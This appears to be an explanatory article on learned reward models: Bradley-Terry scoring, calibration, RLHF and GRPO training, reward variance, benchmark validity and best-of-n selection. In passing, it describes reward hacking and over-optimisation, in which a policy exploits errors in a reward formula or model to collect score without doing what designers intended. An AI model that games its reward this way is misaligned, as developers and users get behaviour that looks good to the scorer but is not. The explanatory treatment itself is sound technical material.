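# How learned reward models are used in language model training and robot control

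## What a reward model is and how its scores can be used

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a video of a robot folding a towel. The standard usually comes from people. Annotators pick the better of two answers or clips, and engineers train the network until its scores agree with those choices. Researchers devised reward models to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. This is still their best-known use, but they now have several others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides their uses for language models into selecting training data, training the language model, and ranking or guiding its outputs when it is in use. In robotics, the scores can be used to label recorded attempts, help choose the next movement or flag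 a failure.

The same reward model may work well for one of these uses and badly for another, largely because training determines only some properties of its scores.

### Policy, reward and trajectory

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The current temperature is the state, and switching the heater on or off is the action. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy maps a state to an action, and a trajectory is the sequence of temperatures and actions in one run. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many runs, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold.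 The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted.

With a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and it usually receives a single reward at the end. A robot policy takes in a camera image and outputs a motor command, which affects the next image. It repeats this cycle many times to complete a task such as folding a towel.

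The thermostat's reward is one line of code, but some rewards need longer formulas. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated walking robot whose reward combines terms for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. They warn that a carelessly made formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, but most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful, so reward models are usually trained on such comparisons.

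### From comparisons to scores

The statistics are older than the networks. Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the later work on it, including the observation that it is a special case of logistic regression. The model gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of the combined strength:

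$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number, so the usual move is to write $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and work with the score $r_i$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

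where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

To turn this into a reward model, engineers typically take a language model that already works and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for prompt $x$, answer $y$ and weights $\theta$. Each training example is a prompt with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability:

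$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. The steeper the loss, the harder a training step pushes the two scores apart. The steepness equals one minus the predicted probability, so it is greatest for pairs scored in the wrong order. It is 0.27 for this pair, but only 0.05 for a pair whose scores already differ by 3 in the right direction.

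Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, not a law of nature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its limitations: it cannot represent ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces helpfulness, safety and accuracy to one number.

The size of the gap between two scores reflects how often annotators disagree. If they choose A over B 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1; if they do so 95 percent of the time, it is about 3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore provide more information about a reward than perfect ones, which provide only an order. Their proof assumes unlimited data and human errors that follow the assumed curve exactly, and real annotators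 satisfy neither condition. The spread of the scores also depends partly on when training stops, because once a network puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further.

At best, the gap between two answers' scores measures how much annotators agree about which answer is better, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. Almost all annotators may prefer one answer because the other has a trivial flaw that is easy to see.

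### The missing zero point

The loss contains only a difference between two scores for the same prompt. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) - r(x, y_r) - c(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r).$$

The constant cancels, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability, 0.73, and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the shift also doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked, or which one is chosen as best. No number of comparisons within prompts can distinguish $r$ from $r'$, and $c(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

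The trouble starts when someone compares scores from different prompts. Here are two prompts with two answers each, before and after adding 3 to everything under prompt B:

| Answer | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Prompt A, second answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B, first answer | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Prompt B, second answer | −0.6 | 2.4 |

Both columns fit the comparisons equally well, but using them to select answers gives different results. Keeping the two highest-scoring of the four answers selects one from each prompt under the original scores and both from prompt B after the shift. Discarding every answer that scores below zero removes one answer under the original scores and none after the shift.

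Chess ratings also need a convention to fix their zero point. If a chain of games links all the players, one convention is enough, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the common one, that all scores sum to zero. If two leagues never play each other, each needs its own convention, and the results give no way to compare ratings between them. In preference data for language models, each prompt is like a separate league because responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole subject areas. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

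Although the loss does not fix the level of a prompt's scores, that level need not be random. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one carries over to others, and the levels may well track quality to some degree. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across prompts, the correlation between the average model score and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the reward models they tested. The levels are therefore informative, but some of those models had learned from ratings, either alongside comparisons or instead of them, and correlations of this size still leave many prompts scored too high or too low relative to others.

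In the same study, fixed score thresholds did not keep a consistent share of answers across datasets. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts, then applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind. For five of the six models, it kept 26 to 35 percent of the answers on the other half and 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. The answers in HelpSteer2 come from other sources, so part of the increase may be a real difference in quality.

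Training on human ratings can set the overall level of a prompt's scores, which comparisons between its answers leave undetermined. If the network predicts a human rating $h(x, y)$ with the squared-error loss $(r(x, y) - h(x, y))^2$, shifting all the scores for a prompt away from its ratings raises the loss, so training corrects the shift. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a related method, training a model to predict user satisfaction on an ordered scale. They argue that it orders answers across different queries more consistently than conventional reward models do, and note that existing benchmarks mostly test comparisons within one query. The advantage did not appear on HelpSteer, where the answers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected with *WildReward* scores had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main models.

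Under a test given by Skalse and colleagues, the lack of a fixed zero does not matter for a particular use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. In reinforcement learning on prompts, adding a prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ to the reward $r(x, y)$ does not change the best policy, because it shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount. The offset also does not change which answer to a single prompt scores highest. However, it can change which answers are kept when a dataset is filtered by a single cut-off, because the offset can differ between prompts.

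### Value functions, checkers, judges and success detectors

Several other things produce numbers that look like rewards, and the literature is loose with the names.

A value function predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished state if a given policy carries on from there. If half a proof is written and every line is valid, a model that grades steps may give it full marks. A value function should give it a high number if the policy that will finish the proof is strong, and a low one if that policy usually gets stuck at this point. The correct value therefore changes as the policy learns, even though the correct grade for the existing steps stays the same. Lambert distinguishes the two kinds of model by their training targets, which are fixed labels for models that predict correctness and fresh attempts by the current policy for value functions. In practice, some process reward models,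 which score the individual steps of a solution, are also trained on estimates of value. Zhong and colleagues describe models whose labels come from sampling many continuations after each step and counting how often they reach the right answer.

A programmed checker uses no learning; it compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against tests. It works only where someone can write the check, which rules out most of what people ask of a chatbot. A checker can be wrong, for instance when a test is missing, but its errors do not grow as answers become less like a set of training examples, as a reward model's may.

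A language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives it instructions, the question and one or two answers, and it writes a verdict. An ordinary language model can do this without training on comparisons, but developers also train models specifically for judging, called generative reward models. Lambert reported in February 2026 that these tended to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks for the task. Judges that rate on a short scale also produce many ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as judges and averaged ten sampled ratings per answer. Even with averaging, 27 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied for one judge and 36 percent for the other.

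A success detector predicts only whether a task is complete. Yu and colleagues define the reward as 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 if not. This reward has a fixed meaning, unlike a score learned from comparisons. But a neat fold and a sloppy one get the same reward if both complete the task, and a policy that never succeeds always gets 0, so it has nothing to learn from.

These names describe roles, and one network can fill several of them. It matters more what form the output takes:

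| Output | Usual source of training signal | Meaning of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | Choices between pairs | Only gaps between scores for the same prompt have a fixed meaning |
| Probability | Labels such as correct or incorrect | Chance that the answer, step or attempt is correct |
| Progress | Distance to a goal, in space or in time | How far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1 |
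| Pairwise choice | Choices between pairs, or instructions alone | Which of two is better, with no score for either one |

Some forms of reward model output are easy to convert into others. Two scalar scores can be turned into a choice, and a probability can be turned into a verdict of success or failure by applying a cut-off. Getting scores from a pairwise judge is harder, because fitting them to its choices requires many comparisons. Some models produce two forms at once, which can contradict each other. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each of two answers an absolute helpfulness score and also ranks them. Its developers give it 4 points for a correct ranking and deduct half a point whenever the scores and the ranking disagree.

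### Questions that separate one use from another

The comparisons a reward model's scores must support depend on how the scores are used. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. When scores are compared only within a prompt like this, the natural measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Selecting the best tenth of a large dataset requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which ranking accuracy within prompts does not test. A fixed threshold, such as stopping a robot when its estimated chance of success falls below 20 percent, requires calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the attempts that a calibrated model rates 80 percent likely to have succeeded, about 80 percent did.

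A reward model can rank attempts perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If it gives every good attempt 0.99 and every bad one 0.98, its ranking is perfect but its scores are useless as probabilities. A model that gives every attempt 0.6, when 60 percent of them succeed, is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them at all. Some confusion comes from the habit of describing the output of a Bradley-Terry reward model as the probability that a text is the preferred one, as Lambert's textbook does in places. The formula gives a probability only for a comparison between two texts. For uses that need a probability for a single answer, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a separate calibration layer to convert the reward model's scores into probabilities.

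It also matters whose behaviour the reward model scores. It learned from the outputs of particular systems, and its accuracy on those says little about outputs of another kind. During reinforcement learning the outputs are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy as it now is, and the policy keeps changing. The usual measure of how far it has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training, is the KL divergence:

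$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is zero when the two are identical. If every answer the new policy produces is twice as likely as it was under the reference, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. When a reward model filters a fixed dataset, the data it scores doesn't shift as a policy is trained, though that data may still be very different from the reward model's training data.

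The amount of search also affects how much a reward model's errors matter. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a quirk that the reward model wrongly scores far above everything else. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers will return one with the quirk about 0.4 percent of the time, while picking from ten thousand will almost certainly return one. Reinforcement learning can be worse still, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common and the next round of sampling starts from there. Over-optimisation means pursuing a reward model's score past the point where true quality begins to fall. Later experiments measure where that point lies. Labelling a fixed set of recordings carries much less of this risk, because the recordings don't change in response to the score.

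Some uses need a score before the behaviour is finished. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on whole answers, so its score for half an answer may mean very little. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories constrain the total reward of an attempt but not how it is divided among the steps. Reward can move from a late step to an early one without changing any total or the result of any comparison. This is harmless for ranking finished attempts, but finding the moment at which a robot went wrong requires labels on the steps, a value function or a progress model.

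The remaining constraint is how soon the scores are needed. A developer who filters a dataset can let a large judge write out its reasoning about every example overnight. In reinforcement learning, the policy can't update until each batch of answers has been scored, so a slow reward model slows the whole run. A robot that chooses among candidate movements needs the scores before the next motor command is due. In both of these cases, a network that reads the input once and outputs a number has a clear advantage over one that writes out its reasoning first, even if the reasoning would lead to a better score.

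## Training a language model against a reward model

Training against a reward model usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. In each round, this model, called the policy, generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the adjusted policy generates the answers for the next round. The whole procedure, including the collection of human comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

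### The objective and the training step

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty helps the policy keep abilities from earlier training and keeps the policy's answers closer to the kind that the reward model learned from.

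For a single answer, the two terms combine into an adjusted reward, $r(x,y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a common setting, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.12 points. If its score is only 0.05 points above the alternatives, the penalty outweighs the gain from making it that likely.

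Multiplying every reward score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. The spread of a Bradley-Terry model's scores depends partly on when its training stopped, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one reward model can be far too small or too large for another.

The algorithm improves the first term by following its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest:

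$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x, y) - b(x)) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to make answer $y$ more likely. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in that direction if the answer scored above a baseline $b(x)$, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. The difference $r - b$ is called the answer's advantage.

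The main algorithms differ in how they calculate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value function to predict the score. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and also divides by its standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give its formula as

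$$A_i = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}_j \, r(x, y_j)}{\text{std}_j \, r(x, y_j)}.$$

RLOO and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so the undetermined offset $c(x)$ of a Bradley-Terry model cancels exactly. The size of the reward gaps between those answers does affect training, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure it.

### How an accurate reward model can slow training down

The argument of Razin and colleagues begins with what ranking accuracy leaves out. A pair counts as correct if the better answer has the higher score, whether the gap is 0.001 or 2. They measure the gaps by the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

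$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reward variance depends mostly on the answers that the policy is likely to produce. A reward model may separate excellent answers from terrible ones by a wide margin and still produce low reward variance if the policy nearly always writes mediocre answers that score about the same.

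The next premise is that the gradient shrinks as the reward variance does. If all likely answers have the same score, training does not favor any of them, and the gradient is zero. If their scores differ slightly, the gradient is small. Earlier work proved this for any policy that uses the softmax function to turn its raw outputs into probabilities, as language models do.

Take three equally likely answers, and a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The gradient for answer $i$ is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score, $\pi_i (r_i - \bar r)$. Two reward models that rank the answers identically then give the following results, leaving out the KL penalty and taking one step with a learning rate of 1:

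| Scores of the three answers | Reward variance | Gradient for the best answer | Its probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.000067 | 0.0033 | 33.4% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 44.8% |

The gradients differ by a factor of 100 and the variances by a factor of 10,000.

A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly during training. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't: when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. The time $t_\gamma$ that the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$ is therefore at least

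$$t_\gamma \geq \frac{\min\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8 L^2 J^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\big)^{1/3}},$$

where $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights during that time. The reward that has to rise by $\gamma$ can be the reward model's score or the true quality of the answers. The variance is the one at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. For the simplified policy of the example, a version of the bound with an exponent of one half applies, and it gives the full factor of 100.

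The bound gives only a minimum training time, so high reward variance does not guarantee fast training. Its constant is also very small. Razin and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, for which $8L^2$ is about 2.1 million, so the formula describes how training time scales but cannot predict how long a real run will take.

All their results assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The direct comparison between an accurate and an inaccurate reward model also assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every possible answer, as in the example. For that case they construct two reward models. The first is perfectly accurate, but its scores are so close together that training takes arbitrarily long. The second gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and scores all other answers close to zero,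 with nearly all pairs of them in the wrong order. Training against the second model is fast if the policy already produces the excellent answer occasionally and the KL penalty is not too strong.

The theorem shows that such reward models exist, but it does not show that accurate ones tend to be slow. The detailed version shows that there are both fast and slow reward models at almost every level of accuracy.

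### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. A published reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgement, so "true quality" in these experiments means ArmoRM's score. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of answers. The policy itself wrote the pairs for 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by other language models. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. It is perfectly accurate because the division doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked.

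| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The shrunken model raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM, but true quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

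After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true quality across the six reward models was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. However, variance and this accuracy rise together in the five trained models, so most of the evidence for distinguishing their effects comes from the sixth, which is artificial. The correlation between variance and the gain was also much weaker in three variations of the experiment: 0.41 with a smaller policy, 0.39 with a different stand-in for human judgement, and 0.26 when the starting policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Averaging variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all four set-ups, but the correlation was only 0.29 in the UltraFeedback set-up.

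The correlation between reward variance and the gain in the reward model's own score was higher, at 0.66 to 0.98. Part of this correlation comes from how the gain is measured, because if a reward model spreads its scores for a prompt twice as widely, the same change in the policy's behaviour produces twice the gain in score.

The theory also predicts that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. The best reward model did differ between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, but it was the least accurate. It also produced the smallest gain in true quality for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, 0.108 compared with 0.176 for the best reward model.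 For the instruction-tuned Llama policy with 3 billion parameters, all four gains were between 0.091 and 0.099, too close to rank the reward models.

### Whether normalising the scores solves the problem

The problem in the three-answer example seems to be the units of the scores. Subtracting each set's average and dividing by its standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which makes the two gradients identical.

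Razin and colleagues normalised each reward model's scores by using it to score ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then dividing by the standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. This puts the reward models on the same overall scale, but the scores they had shrunk a thousandfold, on half of the prompts, stay just as small relative to the rest.

The divisor also includes differences in average score between prompts, which RLOO ignores. Total variance after normalisation is 1, so ArmoRM's reported variance of 0.256 means that roughly three quarters of its variance was between prompts. A reward model can therefore appear to have low reward variance because its average score varies widely from prompt to prompt. In a further set of runs, Razin and colleagues divided by the typical spread within prompts instead. The original variance measure still correlated strongly with the gain in the reward model's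 own score (0.94), but only weakly with the gain in true quality (0.28).

The choice of optimiser also matters. The theory assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, but the experiments used Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. This largely cancels a uniform change of scale, which may be one reason why multiplying all scores by a constant didn't change the trends in preliminary runs. Adam can't correct for score gaps that are large on some prompts and tiny on others.

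GRPO can compensate for small score differences because it normalises the scores for each prompt separately. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, GRPO keeps only the sign of the score difference. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 become +1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and −1 do. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt, but they ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, not with the perfectly accurate model whose scores had been shrunk. The arithmetic suggests that GRPO would remove most of that model's disadvantage, provided the score gaps are much larger than the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

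In the GRPO runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true quality, 0.131, and the one with the highest variance produced a gain of 0.080. With a fine-tuned Llama of the same size, all four reward models produced gains between 0.274 and 0.290, a range no wider than the variation between repeated runs. These results give little sign that higher variance improves true quality under GRPO.

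*MMR1* (2025) argues that the link between reward variance and guaranteed progress carries over to GRPO after "a rescaling of constants". But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so the divisor isn't constant when comparing prompts with different variances.

Normalisation has a drawback when small gaps are mostly error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the variance doubles the bound, other things being equal. In Razin and colleagues' artificial model, the gaps are tiny but always in the right direction, so enlarging them can only help. When a real reward model scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50, the difference may be noise, but GRPO gives it the same weight as a clear preference. Li and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from their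 version of GRPO for this reason.

Normalising rewards within each prompt therefore resolves the strict mathematical objection. The practical difficulty remains for prompts where the reward model barely distinguishes the policy's likely answers, because rescaling cannot add the missing information.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of ranking accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *REWARDBENCH 2*, and tested how well its scores predict a reward model's results in two uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The sixth contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of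 the rainbow.

The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-n selection. A fine-tuned language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for stronger models.

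The second test used 17 reward models for PPO training, starting from the same Tulu model. Before PPO, this model averaged 54.1 points across nine tasks. Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show any decline after that checkpoint. The best-of-16 results cover a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared with the PPO results.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | PPO result | Best-of-16 result |
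|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu models, training prompts from elsewhere | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the deliberately poor reward models, which were trained on reversed preferences. Among the nine decent ones in the first row, a difference of almost 19 benchmark points corresponded to hardly any difference after PPO. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

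The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers. But in training, the highest-scoring one raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 points, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training.

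Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. This advice is based on PPO results from three reward models and one policy, which don't establish why a finished reward model built on a different base model would work less well. In a separate test, reward models gave slightly higher scores to answers from the family of models they were built on, which could pull a policy towards another model's style. Low reward variance for the Tulu policy may also explain the results.

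Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, examined the same question with simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn played the part of the true reward, which gave 90 pairs of a true reward and an imperfect substitute. For each pair they trained one policy on the true reward and one on the substitute, then measured how much of the possible gain the second policy achieved:

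$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J_{r^*}$ is a policy's average true reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The shortfall, called the policy regret, is how much is lost by training on the wrong reward. If the first policy gains 2 points and the second gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The lower figure for PPO fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. But Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so their policies could exploit errors in the reward model more freely than in normal use.

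Wen and colleagues also looked for test sets that better predict the results of training. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, probably because the policy moves towards top answers during training. For best-of-n, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. In their conference slides, they add that, for a fixed budget, scoring more answers per prompt predicts results better than adding prompts.

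Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers from the policy's own model. The correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. This finding conflicts with Razin and colleagues' warning that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues' reward models varied only in label noise, which harms accuracy on every kind of answer, while Razin and colleagues varied whose answers their reward models learned from.

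### Learned rewards beside checkers and rubrics

None of these training algorithms requires a learned reward model. In research from 2025 and 2026, the choice between a learned model and a programmed checker depends mainly on whether someone can specify a correct answer in advance. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), the basic reward comes from a programmed checker, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues use both in one study. They grade competition mathematics with a programmed checker, but no such check exists for their 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, so they score those answers with a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters.

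In chat experiments by Li and colleagues, standard GRPO training with a learned reward raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 31.9 to 48.7 percent on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares answers. But the average number of clearly different answers the model gave when asked the same question repeatedly fell from 5.28 to 2.08. When the researchers multiplied the learned score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in its group, the win rate rose to 55.2 percent and the number of different answers to 5.49.

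Rubrics suit tasks that have no single correct answer but where people can list what a good answer should contain. In *RVPO* (2026), each prompt has its own rubric, with 5 to 17 applicable criteria. The algorithm normalises the scores on each criterion across a group of answers, then combines each answer's scores with a soft minimum, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which that answer does worst. With a plain average, an answer could make up for failing one important criterion by doing well on several minor ones.

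If every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, a checker gives them all the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. *SCOPE-RL* measures the share of prompts that avoid this problem. If a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 92 percent chance of containing no correct answer. When a correct answer does appear, GRPO's normalisation gives it extra weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximises a rescaled version of the success probability $p$. In the idealised case, this multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 when $p$ is 1 percent and 2 when $p$ is 50 percent.

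A learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so it provides a training signal even where a checker would give every answer 0. That signal helps if the reward model gives higher scores to wrong answers that are closer to being right. Otherwise, GRPO enlarges arbitrary differences in score and trains the policy on them.

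## Choosing the best of several answers

A reward model can improve a language model's answers without any further training of the language model. Best-of-n sampling returns only the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to a prompt:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i).$$

Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques to apply extra computing power to a question. A robot can choose among candidate movements in much the same way.

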